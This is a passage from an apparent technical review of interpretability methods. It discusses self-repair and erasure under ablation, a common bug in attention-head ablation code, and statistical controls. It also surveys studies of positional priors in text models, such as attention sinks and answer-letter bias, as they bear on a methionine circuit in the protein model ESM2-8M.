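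Some self-repair happens because ablating one component leaves a later one with less to erase. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to small groups of MLP neurons that behave this way, and the neurons involved differ between prompts.

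This kind of erasure may be routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers without ablating anything. In five of seven language model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it. The average cosine between their outputs was about −0.2, reaching −0.4 for some pairs. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, and the study didn't include protein models.

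Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layers remove the inappropriate ones. If ESM2-8M works this way, silencing a layer could leave in place a feature that the layer would have removed. The isolated methionine circuit lacks layers 3 and 5, which might normally correct the output of the MLPs it keeps. Methionine could then become the top prediction because of an intermediate signal that the full model always removes, and the result would look like a prior that competing circuits normally suppress.

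### Hidden competitors and false releases

Self-repair can hide a competitor or make a supporter look like one. The table shows an invented example of each, with the normalisation held fixed:

| | A competitor that repair hides | A supporter that looks like a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Removed component's direct effect on methionine | −2 → 0 | +1 → 0 |
| A later component's direct effect | 0 → −1.5 | 0 → +2 |
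| Change in methionine's logit | +0.5 | +1 |
| Self-repair | −1.5 | +2 |

In the first case, the removed component was lowering methionine's logit by 2, but a second suppressor replaces most of that effect, so the logit rises by only 0.5. An experimenter who measures only the logit may dismiss the component as unimportant. The negative self-repair value reveals the second suppressor.

Removing one head at a time from GPT-2 Small probably underestimates the effects of its two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10. L10H7 lowers the logit of a repeated word, which leaves the later head, L11H10, less of a prediction to suppress. Removing L10H7 restores the prediction, and L11H10 suppresses it instead. McDougall and colleagues found that the path between the two heads accounted for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

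The second case is more misleading. The removed component supported methionine, but its backup overcompensates, so methionine's logit rises by 1. Rushing and Nanda found tokens for which repair exceeded the head's original direct effect. The backup also resembles a suppressed circuit, since it is inactive in the intact model and writes methionine when the other component is removed.

The removed component's direct effect helps tell these apart. If the removed component directly supported methionine, the newly active one is probably a backup. If it had no direct effect on methionine but changed the newly active component's inputs, it was more likely an upstream gate. It also matters which component becomes active. In ESM2-8M, a released prior should return through L6H8, so methionine returning through another head would be evidence of a second source.

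Even in the name task, a seemingly single repair response has at least two sources. After ablating the name movers, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two copy-suppressing heads. These heads attend to the name less because there is less of a prediction to suppress, while the backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit.

McGrath and colleagues described late MLPs that push against whichever token is leading. If ESM2-8M has an MLP like this, removing it would raise methionine's logit at the first position, where methionine usually leads, and alanine's logit in a long alanine chain. Testing the MLP on inputs with different leading tokens would show whether it opposes methionine in particular.

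Path patching straight to the output measures a component's own effect. The experimenter can then let later components respond and see which ones change. As with erasure, repair is likely to distort the results more for a competitor in an early layer than for L6H8.

### Ablating the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the code removes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that did not. In GPT-2 Small, each of the twelve heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these outputs into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each head has its own block of 64 numbers only before this multiplication, because afterwards every number can contain contributions from all twelve heads.

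The faulty program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's output and left the rest of the chosen head's output in place. The mistake is easy to make because programming libraries let an experimenter attach code to the output of the whole attention module, where the vector also has 768 numbers.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model reads four random words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much the ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions had no heads in common among the five with the largest effects. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads also didn't overlap. Huang doesn't estimate how many published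 results contain this error.

A faulty ablation is hard to detect from its output, since the program still runs normally and produces a ranking of heads. The reliable check is to inspect the vector that enters the output matrix. A correct ablation sets only the chosen head's block of that vector to zero, whereas a faulty one leaves the whole vector unchanged. Huang runs this check automatically before each experiment.

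This problem probably doesn't affect the main result for L6H8. Zeroing the head gave almost exactly the same result as cutting only its attention to BOS, which takes effect before the output matrix. The faulty method would be unlikely to match that result so closely.

### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

A correct ablation can appear to do nothing when accuracy is already near its maximum or minimum. GPT-2 Small chose the right word in 99.5% of Huang's copying examples, so for many heads, ablation could make that word less likely without changing the model's choice. On a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, the model scored 0%, and no ablation could lower that. The log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition, can change in both cases.

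Log-probability would also avoid the floor in methionine's 0% rate, but like the logit gap, it can't separate direct suppression from outvoting.

The size of an effect also means little without a comparison, since removing almost any part of a network does some harm. Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, used one half to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and measured those heads again on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For random groups of five heads, the average was 0.029. Random heads from the same layers averaged 0.051, so the difference isn't due to the layers alone.

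None of the 1,000 random groups in either comparison matched the chosen heads. Huang calculates the p-value as

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random groups and $k$ is the number that do at least as well as the chosen heads. With 1,000 groups and no matches, this gives 0.001, the lowest value the test can produce.

The chosen heads matter for copying, but they may matter for most other tasks too. To check, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference for the chosen heads was 0.139, so their effect on addition must have been about 0.27, roughly two thirds of their effect on copying. Random groups of heads had a difference at least as large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. Huang had decided in advance to run the test once more with 500 examples per task and report the result either way. In that second test,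 the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

In DistilGPT2, the same test gave a difference of 0.492 and a p-value of 0.001, so it can detect heads that are specific to a task. For GPT-2 Small, the evidence supports the claim that removing these heads harms copying more than removing random heads does, but not the claim that they are copying heads. Huang used only zero ablation, and four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an unnatural output can disturb more of the model's later components.

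Results from larger models give more reason for caution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested six tasks in five models with up to four billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more harm than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But when one automated method chose the circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks shared many of the same MLPs. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

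The methionine circuit could have the same weakness, because three of its four modules are whole MLPs, which may be necessary for almost any prediction ESM2-8M makes. A suspected competitor could be just as general, and removing it might restore the methionine prediction only because the model can no longer predict which other amino acid belongs at that position.

### Testing a claim of suppression

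An experimenter who suspects that a component suppresses methionine could proceed in this order, after checking that the code removes the right part of the network:

1. Choose the component on one set of proteins and measure its effect on another. The largest of 120 measured effects is likely to be an overestimate. Closely related proteins should go in the same set, because near-copies would make the second set a weak test.
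2. Record the separate logits of methionine and its strongest rivals, as well as the gap between them. For a claim of direct suppression, methionine's own logit has to rise when the component is gone.
3. Repeat the removal with at least two replacements, such as zeros and an average over internal positions, and calculate the logits with both the new final divisor and the intact one. If only zeros bring methionine back, try an average from inputs where the component is inactive.
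4. Remove random components of the same type from the same layers. A layer of ESM2-8M has only nineteen other heads to compare with a suspect, so even the top rank gives a p-value of just 0.05. Comparing it with heads from several layers allows a stronger result but a looser match.
5. Measure the same removal on an unrelated prediction, such as a masked residue in a segment that occurs twice. If that prediction suffers as much as the one at the original position, the component probably does something more general than suppress methionine.
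6. Restore the component's saved output while other ablations remain in place, or add it to a run where methionine wins. Methionine's logit should fall. Undoing a single ablation is not a test, because it only returns the model to its original state.

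## Positional priors in text models

Researchers have studied position effects in far more detail in text models than in protein models, but rarely to test whether anything suppresses a positional prior. What such a study implies about suppression depends on whether the prior affects which token the model outputs or where it takes information from. It also depends on whether the researchers changed part of the network and, if so, whether they changed a competing circuit or the one that produces the prior.

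### How a preference for early tokens arises

The causal mask restricts each token in a text-generating model to attending only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* attributes the resulting bias towards the first token to the number of routes its information can take to later tokens. For example, the third token can attend to the first directly, or it can attend to the second, which already contains some information from the first.

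Suppose that three tokens each divide their attention equally among the tokens they can see. Multiplying the attention weights of successive layers shows how much of the third token's vector comes from each original token:

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The paper proves that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. The proof works because attention gives every visible token a nonzero weight. But it covers only networks made of attention layers, without MLPs or a residual stream. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, which should slow or prevent this convergence.

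Position encodings that favour nearby tokens pull the other way. If each extra token of distance lowers the match score by $m$, the most influential token after $t$ layers is roughly

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

places back. With $m = 0.1$, that is 57 places after six layers and 114 after twelve, so adding layers shifts the influence towards the beginning. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect, at least when a model relies on its slowly rotating pairs.

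Researchers tested small attention-only networks that read eight labelled items and then labelled a ninth. During training, the relevant item was equally likely to be at any position. In the test, they put the same item at two positions and compared accuracy when the earlier copy was correct with accuracy when the later copy was correct. The networks were more accurate when the earlier copy was correct, and adding layers increased the difference.

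Training data also shaped the bias. When the relevant item was always first or last, two-layer networks with RoPE learned to favour both ends and performed worst on items in the middle. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning. The dip in the middle did not appear when the training data had no positional bias.

A causal mask can't explain ESM2's methionine preference, because ESM2 attends in both directions. The effect of training data is more relevant, but the experiments on it compare whole networks trained under different conditions and concern where a network takes information from. They therefore don't identify a circuit or another circuit that competes with it.

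### Attention to the first token in GPT-2

Many trained text models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the cause in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector $p_j$ to the embedding of the token at position $j$ instead of using RoPE.

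The circuit works in three steps:

1. The first layer's MLP transforms the first position's vector, which gives the first token a few extremely large values.
2. In later layers, the key matrices carry these values into the first token's key.
3. Each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to all its queries. This bias points in much the same direction as the first token's key.

The bias adds the following term to the match score for token $j$:

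$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K\, x_j)$$

The term doesn't depend on which token is doing the attending, so a large value at the first position draws attention from every later token. To test the circuit, Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a passage gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in most of the later layers:

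| Intervention | Attention to first token | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the first two positions' vectors as transformed by the MLP | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
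| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three largest values | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero three random parts of the key matrices | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The two swaps are the most informative comparison. Both took place after the first layer's MLP, but only swapping the transformed vectors had much effect, so later layers depend on the MLP's transformed version of the position vector. Zeroing the word embedding shows that the first token's identity hardly matters. Skipping all MLPs is harder to interpret because it disrupts much more than the proposed circuit. Nearly half of the attention remains without the query bias, so the bias can't be the only cause.

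Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without a query bias, or without learned position vectors, also have attention sinks. Attention sinks must therefore have different causes in different models, and a circuit found in GPT-2 may not exist in a model that uses RoPE.

The interventions show what produces the prior, but none of them removes anything that competes for the heads' attention. GPT-2's heads attend to the first token without necessarily favouring any particular next word, whereas L6H8 in ESM2-8M writes methionine as a result of attending to BOS.

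### What attribution can establish

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured position effects without changing the network. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on eight texts. They moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so the same words appeared at all ten positions. At each layer, they used gradients to estimate how much the vector at each position contributed to the logit of the next word.

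The resulting profiles, averaged over words, hardly changed between texts or when the researchers shuffled the words of a text, with correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that the overall pattern doesn't depend on grammar or meaning, but weaker evidence about the smaller features of the profile, because the most recent word dominates the correlation. For example, suppose two profiles both give the most recent word 54% of the importance, but one gives the first word 8% and the other gives it 4%. If they differ by only half a percentage point at each of the other positions, their correlation is still about 0.996.

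Rahimi and colleagues also report that later layers rely more on recent words. The last two words account for 30% to 40% of the importance in early layers, and the last word alone accounts for nearly all of it in the final layer. Part of this increase follows from the architecture, because the model computes its prediction from the last position's vector, and no other position can affect the prediction after the final layer. By then, attention may have copied information from the first word into that vector, but the method attributes that information to the last position. The profiles therefore show where information is at each layer, which may not be where it came from.

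A fixed positional profile is only an average, because the effect of position also depended on the type of word. Words such as "the" and "of" had relatively more influence when they were recent, while nouns and verbs had relatively more when they were early.

Attribution of this kind could help locate an active prior, but it would probably miss one that a gate has switched off. It also can't show what the model would predict if a competing circuit were absent.

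### Position against content

Position competes more directly with content when a model has to find one item in a list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied this in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier work had suggested that models answer "What does Ann love?" by working out which clause mentions Ann and retrieving the answer from that position.

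Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered two alternatives. A lexical mechanism looks for the word that goes with "Ann", while a reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself. The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" If the text reads "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, so searching for a name that goes with "tea" won't find "Tim".

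To separate the mechanisms, they patched activations between two prompts. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the last token's whole residual vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

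| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The word that goes with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| None (no patch) | | tea |

With lists of 20 clauses, Gemma 2 2B mostly gave the positional answer when the copied position was near either end of the list. When the position was in the middle, it gave that answer only about 20% of the time. The positional signal there was spread over several neighbouring clauses, and the other two mechanisms had more influence.

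They then fitted a formula that adds up the three signals to give a score for the answer in each clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, while the other two terms each support a single clause. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that always picked the clause at $i_P$ scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the clauses as equally likely.

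The formula only adds the mechanisms' contributions, so its good fit suggests that they mostly compete by outweighing one another. The actual logits also show some interaction. When the lexical and positional mechanisms selected nearby clauses, the lexical signal grew and the positional signal shrank. The lexical signal was also weaker when it fell close to the reflexive one.

Removing the positional term from the formula lowered the similarity to about 0.67. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this an ablation, although it changes only their description of the model. The drop shows that an accurate description needs the positional mechanism, but it doesn't show what the model would answer without that mechanism.

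One of their checks tests for a suppressor. When they copied in a pointer to "cod", a word absent from the original prompt, the model didn't answer "cod". The pointer might have had no matching word in the prompt, or the model might suppress answers that aren't in the prompt. To find out which, they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word itself. The model then answered "cod", so nothing in the remaining layers was blocking absent words.

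One could test for competition by deleting only the lexical signal and checking whether the model then gives the positional answer. The main patching experiments can't test this because they replace all three signals together.

### Different rules from the same training data

Which mechanism dominates may differ between training runs. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained models with 26 million parameters on lists of invented facts that change. Put into words, a list might give Ann's city as Rome three times and later as Paris once, followed by a question about her city. The right answer is always the most recent value. That value is also always the one stated least often, so a model that picks the rarest value would be right every time.

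To test whether the trained model relies on recency or rarity, Liao and Liang edited the test lists. They kept the first "Rome" and changed the other copies to "Paris", which left Paris as the most recent value but made Rome the rarest. If the model favours Rome more after this edit, its answer depends on rarity.

The experiment had 25 conditions, which differed in the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question. Each condition included three models trained with different random seeds. All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly. In 13 conditions, however, the share of lists on which the edit favoured the rarest value differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme condition, the three shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Testing more lists wouldn't have revealed this variation, because the standard error within a single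 model was only about 0.025.

Liao and Liang explain that training can't distinguish between two rules that always give the same answer. Models trained on data with more repetitions tended to depend more on rarity, but the rule any single model used depended largely on chance.

When the models were slow to learn to look up the right fact, they first spent thousands of training steps copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. If the answer is equally likely to be at any of three distances, this shortcut is right a third of the time, and accuracy levelled off within 2% of that. Models consistently abandoned the shortcut sooner when the old value was repeated more often. Depending on the seed, this took an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps with three repetitions and 740 to 1,180 steps with eight.

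The test could also give misleading results before a model had learned to look up facts. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before that point strongly suggested that the model favoured repeated values, although it had no mechanism for choosing between the two values.

It is unclear whether the models later unlearn the shortcut or keep it as a positional prior that the lookup circuit outweighs, since near-perfect accuracy is compatible with both. A direct test would be to ablate the lookup circuit in a finished model and see whether fixed-distance copying returns, but Liao and Liang didn't do this. Their results also suggest caution about ESM2-8M, because Jedryszek and Crook examined a single trained model. Another training run could predict methionine equally well but keep it out of later positions in a different way.

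### Weakening the prior itself

Most interventions on position bias try to reduce it so that the model uses content better. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to retrieve an entry from a list of 50. The model did worst when the correct entry was in the middle. They changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the correct entry's tokens could attend only to one another, much as the first entry's tokens do. Later layers then attended more to that entry, and accuracy rose. Because the later layers' masks and position encodings were unchanged, the positional information must have reached them through the residual stream.

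They next searched for channels, individual numbers in the residual vector, that rise or fall steadily with position. They multiplied one such channel by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, whichever worked best on a small set of examples, and applied the change only when computing the last token's attention. This improved performance by up to 15.2% on a test of finding information in the middle of a text. Because a negative factor reverses the channel's signal instead of removing it, as a factor of 0 does, an improvement with a negative factor could come from adding an opposite bias that cancels others elsewhere in the model.

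*One Bias After Another* describes a similar experiment on reward models. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal vectors that distinguishes lists with the correct answer first from lists with it last, and removed that direction. The positional bias fell in several models but didn't disappear, and the size of the effect varied. The direction may have captured only part of the positional information, or the bias may have more than one source.

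Multiple-choice letters are a closer parallel to methionine if models favor the letter "A", which is a fixed output, rather than the first slot. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote their own questions and answer options. Llama models tended to make A the correct answer in two of the three tasks, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to choose B. When the researchers removed the letters, many models placed the correct answer first even more often, so the preference for the first slot doesn't depend on the letter "A".

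Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of the letter preference in GPT-2. They used only questions whose correct answer was not A. The large model still chose A in 97.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the small model in 32% to 63%. Analysis with the logit lens indicates that a few MLP neurons in late layers strongly promote A. The last one or two MLPs favour the correct letter over A, but too weakly to reverse the earlier contributions, so the prior seems to outweigh the content here.

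Li and Gao then changed the output vector $v$ of a neuron that promotes A:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - u_{\text{A}} + 8\,u_{\text{other}}$$

The edit subtracts the vector that the model uses to score A and adds eight times the vector for another letter, so it promotes that letter far more than it weakens the prior. After one such edit, GPT-2 Small correctly answered 100% of the test questions from ARC, a science exam benchmark. A model of that size is very unlikely to have known all the answers. Li and Gao use the same notation for the added letter as for the correct one, so the edit may have supplied the answer. Their other method, swapping a head's attention to A with its attention to the correct option, also requires knowing the answer. These results show that the edited neurons can control the output, but not that the preference for A was hiding the model's knowledge.

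### When correcting a bias doesn't change the answers

A newer study of option order shows how much can remain after the preference for a letter is weaker. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 versions of openly available models on twelve benchmarks. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once under every letter. A common measure of bias is the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter. Ok and colleagues proved that, with balanced rotations, it is a product:

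$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its chosen option when the options are reordered. The skew measures how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across the option letters. A model with a 40% flip rate and a skew of 0.1 scores 0.04. A model with a 10% flip rate and a skew of 0.4 gets the same score, although it changes its answers much less often.

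One standard correction estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides the letter's probability by that amount, which is equivalent to subtracting a constant from its logit. This mainly reduced the skew and left almost all the flips. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from the reverse order stopped the flips on about a third of the affected questions, but some of these then consistently got the same wrong answer.

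Flips were most common when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. This suggests that the letter preference often determines the answer when the model has little other evidence. In those cases, weakening the preference allows another small influence to determine the answer, rather than revealing one with strong support. Ok and colleagues used only output probabilities, so they can't identify which components produce the preference or the uncertainty.

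### Removing the competitor instead

Weakening a prior tests whether it influences the output. Removing its competitor tests whether the prior would determine the output if nothing opposed it. Suppose a positional prior supports A and evidence from the question supports C, with these invented logits:

| | Visible prior: A / C | Hidden prior: A / C |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5 / 3, A wins | 3 / 5, C wins |
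| Prior halved | 2.5 / 3, C wins | 1.5 / 5, C wins |
| Support for C removed | 5 / 0, A wins | 3 / 0, A wins |

Halving the prior changes the answer only when the prior was determining it. If the prior was outweighed, the answer stays the same, and an experimenter who records only answers could conclude that no prior exists. Removing the support for C reveals the prior. ESM2-8M's internal positions resemble the case where the prior is outweighed, except that gating also weakens the methionine signal there.

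The visible prior competes with the answer C, so an experiment like that of Yu and colleagues does remove a competitor to content. It tests whether position was overriding content, while the ESM2 experiment tests whether other circuits were overriding a positional default.

The studies differ in the kind of prior they examine and in what they change:

| Study | What the prior affects | What the researchers changed |
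|---|---|---|
| *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* | Where information comes from | Masks, position encodings and training data |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Where heads attend | Position vectors, MLPs, query biases and keys |
| Rahimi and colleagues | Where information comes from | Nothing inside the network |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Where information comes from | The last token's residual vector |
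| Liao and Liang | Where information comes from | Training data and test lists |
| Yu and colleagues | Where information comes from | Causal masks and one residual channel |
| *One Bias After Another* | Which listed option the model favours | One internal direction |
| *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* | Where the model places the correct answer | Option letters in the prompt |
| Li and Gao | The output letter | MLP vectors and attention weights |
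| Ok and colleagues | The output letter | Output probabilities |

Together, these papers show that positional preferences can come from the architecture or the training data, can be carried by specific components, and can outweigh content. None of them repeats the ESM2 isolation test with a circuit that favours a fixed output.

The closest result comes from Li and Gao, who replaced multiple-choice questions with random words or characters. GPT-2 still tended to choose A, especially in its two largest versions. Random text removes evidence for the other letters, much as masking the alanine chain removed support for alanine, but the experiment doesn't show which components had been using that evidence.

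GPT-2 Small would be a good model for the missing experiment because it has neurons that promote A but often gives another answer. An experimenter could isolate those neurons and the components that feed them on the prompts where the full model doesn't answer A. If A became the top prediction, comparing A's own logit and the neurons' activity with their values in the full model would help identify what had suppressed the preference for A.
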